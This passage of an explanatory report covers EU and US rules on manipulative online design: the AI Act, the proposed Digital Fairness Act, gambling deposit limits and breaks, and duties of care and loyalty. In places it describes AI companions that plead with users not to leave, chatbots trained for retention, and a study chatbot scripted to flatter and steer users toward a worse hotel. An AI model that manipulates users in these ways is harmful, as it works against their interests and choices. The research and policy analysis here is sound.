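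But Article 25 covers only platforms, meaning services that store users' content and spread it to the public. A private chat with an AI companion or a game with no public content may fall outside it. It also doesn't apply to practices that the 2005 directive or EU data protection law already covers, which excludes much of what companies do to sell things. Germany's advisory council on consumer affairs, SVR Verbraucherfragen, complains in *Perspectives for a Digital Fairness Act* (2026) that nobody can tell which dark patterns Article 25 still covers.

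The AI Act approaches manipulation through the harm it does. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if all of the following are true:

- The techniques materially distort people's behaviour, or are meant to.
- They do so by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision.
- People take decisions they would not otherwise have taken.
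- Those decisions cause significant harm, or are reasonably likely to.

Lawmakers rejected the premise that openly disclosed influence can't manipulate. The Act's preamble refers to techniques that people may notice and still be unable "to control or resist". A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again only if significant harm is likely.

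Under the Commission's guidelines of February 2025, significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and authorities should consider how severe and lasting it is and whether small harms add up. One of their examples is a game that uses AI to study individual children and give them unpredictable rewards that encourage compulsive play. Another is a companion app that makes users emotionally attached and encourages addiction-like behaviour, with suicide as a possible result. The guidelines don't count loneliness as a "specific social or economic situation", since anyone can feel lonely, so a case about a lonely adult would have to rely on the ban on manipulative techniques.

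Most of the practices in the companion-app experiments fall below the harm threshold. An extra 80 seconds with Jessie is not significant harm, and nobody has yet studied what months of such replies do to regular users. A dollar auction or a loot box with fixed odds isn't an AI system, so the Act could apply only if a company used AI to decide whom to target or when.

### The Digital Fairness Act

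On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a law that would cover many of the practices these rules miss. The *Digital Fairness Act* (European Commission, 2026) would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation, which applies directly in every member state without 27 national laws. It would keep the old ban on unfair practices and add a chapter on dark patterns, addictive design and games, among other things.

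Article 10 would prohibit any trader from running an online interface in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distorts their economic behaviour. The wording resembles Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that Article 10 would cover every business with an online interface, not only platforms. An annex lists designs that would be unfair in all circumstances, and the Commission could add to the list without going back to the legislature. Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that the list has ten designs so far, including false claims of low stock, pre-ticked boxes and nagging pop-ups.

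For products that exploit the biases discussed here, the proposal combines three kinds of rule.

| | What companies must disclose | What they may not do | What users can control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative interfaces | Nothing specific | Use them at all | Nothing specific |
| Loot boxes | The odds | Sell them to minors | Every player can disable them |
| In-game currencies | The real-money value of each item | Leave them switched on by default for minors | Parents can switch them on |
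| Pay-to-win and pay-to-progress purchases | Nothing specific | Sell them to minors | Nothing specific |
| Features that encourage compulsive use | Nothing specific | Refuse adults an off switch | Adults can switch them off |

Accounts of the odds rule differ on how specific the odds must be. Petrov (2026), in *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games*, describes the rule as requiring games to show which types of item can appear and the odds for each type. Mobilegamer.biz's *EU's draft Digital Fairness Act takes aim at loot boxes* (2026), based on a draft leaked the day before, reported that games would have to show the probability of each item. If odds for each type are enough, games could keep publishing tier odds like those in Apex Legends, which don't tell a player her chance of getting the item she wants.

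The currency rule is more demanding. When an item has no direct price in money, the company would have to work out its value from the full amount the player paid, ignoring bonuses and bulk discounts. If 1,000 coins normally cost €10, a 1,000-coin item would be labelled €10, even for a player who got her coins in a cheaper bundle. The effect on spending will probably be modest, judging by Bertrand and Morse's experiment with payday loans.

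The proposal does not change loot boxes for adults. Someone who reads the odds and keeps drawing because of what she has already spent gets no further protection from the loot box rule. The switch could help her if she uses it while she is calm and can't easily reverse it mid-session. Pay-to-bid auctions probably aren't "paid-for variable reward systems", the proposal's term for loot boxes, prize wheels and card packs, because a bidder's result depends on other bidders rather than on a random draw. A regulator would then have to challenge the countdown under the general ban.

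Companion apps are different, because the list of banned designs includes repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. That sounds very like a character who pleads with a user after each goodbye. The final text or a court will have to settle whether a character's lines count as part of an "interface". Article 17, on compulsive use, mentions certain interactions with AI alongside autoplay, endless scrolling and streaks. The proposal also makes clear that continuing to use a service is a commercial decision, so a company that manipulates a user into staying for another hour could be breaking consumer law even if the user spends nothing.

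### Early criticism

The off switch has drawn the sharpest criticism from digital rights campaigners. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, notes in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that the Commission considered switching off addictive features by default for everybody, but rejected the idea partly because it would disrupt business models and customers' experience. Of the consultation respondents who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% wanted such features to be opt-in. Domínguez de Olazábal expects confusing menus like the ones for cookies, and worries that companies will use the off switch as a defence against accusations of manipulation.

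That worry seems well founded. Research on defaults gives good reason to expect that most people will leave the features on. An off switch that few people use would serve the same purpose under Article 17 as an unread licence does in contract law, as proof that the customer had a choice. The Commission's reasoning has some support, though, because people in Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues' survey found autoplay acceptable on average.

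Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, are more favourable. They welcome the Commission's power to update the rules, but want it to cover the whole list of banned practices, including those offline. They also approve of the new definition of vulnerability, which goes beyond categories such as age and disability to include personal circumstances. However, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, a circumstance counts only if it is "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Domínguez de Olazábal argues that online vulnerability is situational, and that tiredness, loneliness or money trouble can change how anyone responds to pressure. Someone who is bored and a bit lonely at midnight is a likely customer for a companion app, but might not meet the gravity test.

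Before the proposal, academics had suggested a more general solution. In a brief, the DSA Observatory (2026), a research project on EU platform law, suggested treating the exploitation of a customer's digital vulnerability as a breach of professional diligence in itself. Regulators would then not have to find the tactic on a list, but companies would find it harder to know in advance what was allowed.

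Games companies think the proposal already goes much too far. Two trade bodies, Video Games Europe and the European Games Developer Federation, called it "unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate" in a statement reported in Mobilegamer.biz's *Unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate* (2026). They say it would leave players with fewer games and undermine protections that work, such as age ratings and parental controls. Germany's games association objects that the same bans would apply to a 6-year-old and a 17-year-old.

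The trade bodies' most concrete complaint is about how a regulator would decide that a game is aimed at minors. Age ratings could serve as evidence, and the trade bodies read this as covering every game rated below 18. Since June 2026, PEGI, the European ratings system, has given games that sell random items a rating of at least 16. Petrov points out that, on the trade bodies' reading, a game rated 16 for selling random items would count as aimed at minors and so could not sell them to the players it is rated for. In practice, a publisher that wanted to keep its card packs would need an 18 rating, and would still have to refuse players it knew to be younger. This looks like a drafting problem that the legislature could fix without giving up the ban.

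Retailers argue that existing law is enough if it is enforced. EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) includes a statement in which three of their associations cite their own 2024 study in support. The German advisory council had already replied that enforcement can only be as good as the rules. The FTC's cases partly support both sides. The agency won large sums under general laws, but Amazon's customers waited years for refunds, and a regulator with a list of banned designs would have had less to prove.

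State lotteries want an exemption from the proposed Digital Fairness Act. Tupikova (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act Covers Gambling, European Lotteries Object* that the proposal does not exclude gambling, so lotteries and casinos would have to follow it as well as their national rules.

BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations, welcomed the proposal as a way to give people back control of their time and money, but had asked for more. Its *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2025) called for a ban on paid loot boxes and premium currencies for everyone, and for companies to switch off potentially addictive features by default. For adults, the Commission instead chose to have companies disclose loot box odds and let users switch those features off, which is close to what a supporter of informed choice would have recommended.

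The Commission estimates that the proposals could save consumers up to €13.7 billion a year, according to EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026). That figure includes a value for lost time, so not all of it would be money returned to consumers. An accompanying proposal would let the Commission itself investigate companies in the largest cross-border cases and fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

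None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, still have to take positions and agree on a text, and either may change the proposal substantially. The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force.

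## Protections that do not depend on reading

The proposed Digital Fairness Act would let adults switch off loot boxes and compulsive features, but only people who switched them off would benefit. Some other measures work even if a customer never reads a notice or opens a settings menu. Gambling companies have tried several of these on real customers.

### Limits set in advance

A deposit limit caps how much a customer can pay into a gambling account in a day, week or month. If the limit is binding and low enough to make a difference, it could repair the argument's third and fourth premises, because it puts a figure on the costs that follow her opening agreement and stops her from depositing more when she can't stop herself.

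Voluntary limits often fail to protect people, who may never set one or may later raise or remove it. In *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity*, Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring (2019) randomly prompted some new customers of a Finnish gambling company to set a limit. Among 4,328 people who mostly played slots, 45% of those prompted at registration set one, compared with 6.5% of those who got no prompt. Yet the prompted groups didn't lose significantly less over the next 90 days, even among the most active tenth of players. Customers who reached their limit saw a link for changing it, and about a third of those who set limits raised or removed them, even though increases took a week to take effect.

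*Encouraging and evaluating limit-setting among on-line gamblers* (Heirene and Gainsbury, 2021), an Australian trial, found that people who set limits then bet and lost less, but they may already have decided to cut down. Only 0.71% of the customers who received messages about limits set one, according to *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* (Riley, Oakes and Lawn, 2024).

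Many limits are also very high. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British research company, reports that about one in five British gambling accounts had a deposit limit, and more than a third of those limits were above £50,000. The suggested amounts may have encouraged this. The gambling company bet365 offered amounts of up to £100,000, and in a field trial customers chose limits about 45% lower when it removed the high suggestions, though the fall in their deposits was not statistically significant. *Changes to customer-led tools* (Williams, 2025) explains that since October 2025, British gambling companies have had to ask new customers to set a limit before their first deposit and let them type in any amount, which can still be £100,000.

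Companies may not choose better limits than customers do. *Virtual harm reduction efforts for Internet gambling* (Broda, LaPlante and colleagues, 2008) found that only 160 of 47,000 customers exceeded the deposit limits that one betting site set for them.

The Netherlands has gone further. Since October 2024, the regulator has expected companies to block further deposits once a customer's deposits exceed her withdrawals by €700 in a month, or €300 if she is under 24. A company can lift the block if it has reason to think she can afford more. The Netherlands Gambling Authority's *Measurement of effects on online gambling* (2026) compares the months before and after the change.

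| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts losing more than €1,000 a month | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Share of companies' revenue from those accounts | 74% | 21% |
| Average monthly loss per account | €116 | €81 |
| Monthly searches for illegal gambling sites | 765,000 | 941,000 |

The limits probably caused most of the drop, although this wasn't an experiment and a gambling tax rose in January 2025. The large losses fell immediately, before the tax changed. The second row also shows how heavily the business had relied on a small number of accounts.

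The limits apply to each company separately, and Dutch gamblers have about 2.4 accounts on average. Someone with three accounts could deposit €2,100 in a month before any company had to step in. A Dutch evaluation described in CMS's *Netherlands issues first evaluation of online gambling rules* recommends exploring a limit that covers all licensed companies. Germany already has one, of €1,000 a month. Marionneau, Luoma and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-setting in online gambling*, found no other limit of this kind among 30 European countries.

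Illegal sites are a harder problem. Later Dutch figures, reported in Focus Gaming News' *Dutch gambling figures suggests protection measures may have hurt channeling*, suggest that 91% of gamblers use only legal sites, but that those sites get only 53% of the money. Many of the heaviest spenders may therefore be gambling on illegal sites, where the limits don't apply.

*One size does not fit all* points out that a single limit may also be too loose for people on low incomes and too strict for people on high ones. Basing limits on income would help, but companies would have to check their customers' finances.

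Self-exclusion, in which a gambler bans herself from a site or venue, is in effect a limit of zero. Riley and colleagues' review describes several studies in which people gambled less or had fewer symptoms after excluding themselves, though they often broke the ban. In one program, about a third of participants gambled at a venue they had excluded themselves from. In another study, more than two-thirds of online poker players returned to gambling after their first exclusion.

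### A dollar auction with a cap

The dollar auction shows how much depends on the design of a limit. In the earlier example, Ann ended up owing $1.45. If Ben won with a bid of $1.50, the auctioneer collected $2.95 for a dollar. Now suppose everyone agrees beforehand on a maximum bid, and the auctioneer refuses anything higher. When one bidder reaches the maximum c, the other is stuck at least 5 cents below it, so the auctioneer collects at most

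2c − $0.05.

| Maximum bid | Most the runner-up can lose | Most the auctioneer can collect | Auctioneer's best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $0.45 | $0.95 | loses $0.05 |
| $0.55 | $0.50 | $1.05 | gains $0.05 |
| $1.00 | $0.95 | $1.95 | gains $0.95 |
| $1.50 | $1.45 | $2.95 | gains $1.95 |
| None | No limit | No limit | No limit |

A 50-cent cap reduces Ann's possible loss by a dollar, but it also means the auctioneer always loses money on the bids. He won't hold the auction unless he can earn something another way. If he charged 20 guests 10 cents each to take part, he could make up to $1.95, and no guest would lose more than 55 cents.

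Bidders who choose their own caps would probably choose less protective ones. The Swiss students mostly set limits at or below the value of the prize, and a limit equal to its value corresponds to the $1.00 row. Enforcing such limits would have prevented the worst overbidding, but a runner-up could still have lost nearly the full value of the prize.

A publicly known cap also gives bidders the shared budget that O'Neill's solution requires. With a cap of $1.00, his formula gives an opening bid of 5 cents. Nobody else should then bid, because the first bidder could answer anything below $1.00 by bidding $1.00. Real bidders may not work this out, but they would have the information to do so.

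The cap has to apply to bids. A promise that nobody will lose more than 50 cents, however high the bidding goes, protects bidders less than it seems to. Once Ann has bid 50 cents and fallen behind, another bid can't increase her loss and might reduce it. Two sensible bidders could therefore go on to $1.45, at which point the auctioneer would collect $1.95. A cap on the price of each attempt, like the one on Freysa's message fees, doesn't limit a player's total spending.

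### Pauses and fresh decisions

Companies could also make customers stop and decide again. A pause is meant to bring the third premise closer to true by making later payments more like fresh decisions. Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues (2023), in *Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling*, tested longer pauses on customers of Norway's state gambling company, who already had to take a 90-second break after an hour of play. They randomly gave some customers breaks of 5 or 15 minutes instead.

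Longer breaks led gamblers to stay away longer than they had to. Among those who typically returned within about ten seconds of a break ending, a 15-minute break increased the extra time away almost twentyfold, which is still a small increase in absolute terms. Most of the effect disappeared when the company went back to 90-second breaks. An earlier analysis of the experiment found that people bet as much as before when they returned, and that telling them how much they had won or lost in the past day made no difference.

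A pilot study had more hopeful results for showing people their spending totals. McGivern, Hussain and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of pop-up warning messages of losses on expenditure*, had 45 students play a rigged roulette game with £1,000 of pretend money. Students who saw how much they had spent before each of four bets staked an average of £150 over the four bets, compared with £235 for those who saw a general warning that gambling is risky and £306 for those who saw only an instruction to press OK. The Norwegian result deserves more weight because those gamblers were risking their own money.

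A spending total can also backfire, as reminders of a likely loss did in Balyeat's dollar auctions. A better prompt might include expected losses as well as past spending. On Swoopo, a beginner could have been shown that she had spent $90, and that another 100 bids would cost $75 and lose her about $60 on average. She would then have to confirm the purchase. This is still a disclosure, but the site could no longer treat her first click as agreement to whatever came later.

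Comprehension checks address the second premise, that people understand what matters. A game could block another draw until the player showed she knew her earlier failures hadn't improved her odds. The review *Responsible product design to mitigate excessive gambling* lists experiments in which short educational animations corrected slot players' beliefs and made them exceed their limits less often. But in the Swiss dollar auctions, questions about earlier groups' results helped much more than questions about the rules, so a check should probably also cover what usually happens to players.

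All these measures require some effort from the customer. In one attempt to strengthen deposit limits, the Behavioural Insights Team (2021) added commitment devices, which led fewer people to set limits. Switching risky features off by default requires much less effort. It helps with the fourth and fifth premises, because a user doesn't have to resist a pleading character unless she has asked for one. A company could still nag her to turn the feature on, so a default needs a rule against repeated requests.

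### A dog that barks at chatbots

Another approach is to have software monitor the conversation and warn the user. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) built software that shows an animated dog beside a chatbot conversation. The dog barks when a separate AI model detects flattery, favouritism towards a brand, claims to have human feelings, topics the user didn't ask for, or harmful advice.

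The researchers tested it on 150 Americans, who used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation. They instructed the chatbot to use a manipulative tactic in 10 of its 28 replies. Some participants got no help. Others read a briefing beforehand, and some of these also wrote an example of a manipulative message. During the conversation, the rest saw warnings that they either could dismiss or had to answer in writing.

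| Help | Followed the chatbot's manipulative suggestions |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Warning they could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning they had to answer | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable warning made a statistically significant difference. In the clearest example, people chose between two real hotels, and the chatbot praised the one that cost more and had worse ratings. Half of the people without help chose it, compared with 13% of those who saw dismissable warnings. Requiring people to write a reply didn't help any further, perhaps because it distracted them from the decision.

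The detector agreed with the researchers' script 92% of the time when they were selecting a detector, but only about 80% of the time during the experiment. Most of the disagreements were warnings about replies that weren't meant to be manipulative. The study measured compliance only with manipulative suggestions, so the warnings may simply have made people warier of everything the chatbot suggested. Each group had only 30 people, and participants didn't have to stay in the hotels they chose.

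A barking dog is arguably just another disclosure, because users still have to notice it and act on it, although it is well timed and comes from software independent of the chatbot company's interests. People who saw the warnings were no better at flagging manipulative messages and reported no greater awareness of manipulation afterwards, even though some of them chose differently. Poonsiriwong and colleagues call such software "a second layer of persuasion" and want it to be independently audited and, because it has to read every message, to run on the user's own device. It might help with the fifth premise, but nobody has tested it on users who are fond of the chatbot character it warns them about.

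### Duties of care and loyalty

A duty of care would require a company to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, whereas the other protections let it design whatever it likes and then add a safeguard. *It's Time for Accountability* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) proposes such a duty for chatbot companies, limited to harms to minors. A company would have to test its product for those harms and publish the results, and courts could hold it liable if it had been careless. No federal law requires such tests. In July 2026, a member of Congress introduced a narrower bill that would bar companies from offering minors chatbot features designed to create emotional dependence or compulsive use, according to IANS's *US bill targets addictive AI chatbots* (2026).

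A duty of loyalty is stricter. Trustees and lawyers owe one to the people they serve, and the law professors Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have proposed extending it to companies that people trust with their personal data. Under this duty, a company could make money from its users, but not by working against their interests. The duty addresses the sixth premise because it could make a company answerable for taking unfair advantage of people even if they had agreed to the deal.

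A duty of care and a duty of loyalty would treat a companion's goodbye differently. Suppose tests show that "I want to say one more thing" keeps users for another 80 seconds and does them no measurable harm. A company could probably satisfy a duty of care with that evidence. To satisfy a duty of loyalty, it would also have to show that the line served users, for example by showing that most of them chose to keep it when offered an easy way to turn it off. A company that only had figures for extra messages would have no defence. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites leaked documents in which Meta gave "re-engagement and user retention" as its aim in training chatbots to message users first. That aim would be hard to defend in court under a duty of loyalty.

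Good intentions might not be enough to meet either duty. Dickinson (2026), in *Dark Patterns and Consumer Protection Law for App Makers*, points out that routine testing can produce manipulative designs by accident. A test might show that swapping the "yes" and "no" buttons gets more people to join a mailing list, when the swap has only confused them. A company would therefore have to find out why a design worked before keeping it.

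Companies could reasonably complain that such duties are vague. Dickinson criticises a study that found dark patterns in 95% of 240 popular apps, because it counted any design that seemed to benefit the company instead of the user. A duty of loyalty read that broadly would condemn almost every free app. A cap on bids is clearer, because an auctioneer can easily tell whether he has accepted a bid above it. Regulators could reduce the uncertainty by listing practices that always break the duty and publishing examples of acceptable tests.

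Cost is another concern. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 state chatbot safety bills and warns that a patchwork of rules would complicate compliance without protecting children much. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms, and worries that stricter laws would cut children off from useful tools. Large companies could afford the required tests more easily than small ones, and they are also trying to shape the rules. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies want state laws to exempt some of their key products.

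The worry about losing products that people enjoy is most serious for adults. A company afraid of lawsuits might remove every jealous or needy character, including those that users deliberately chose. A loyalty rule could protect these choices by treating a setting that the user turned on, and could easily turn off, as good evidence of what she wanted. The proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation avoids this problem by covering only minors, so it would not protect an adult whose AI companion begs her to stay.
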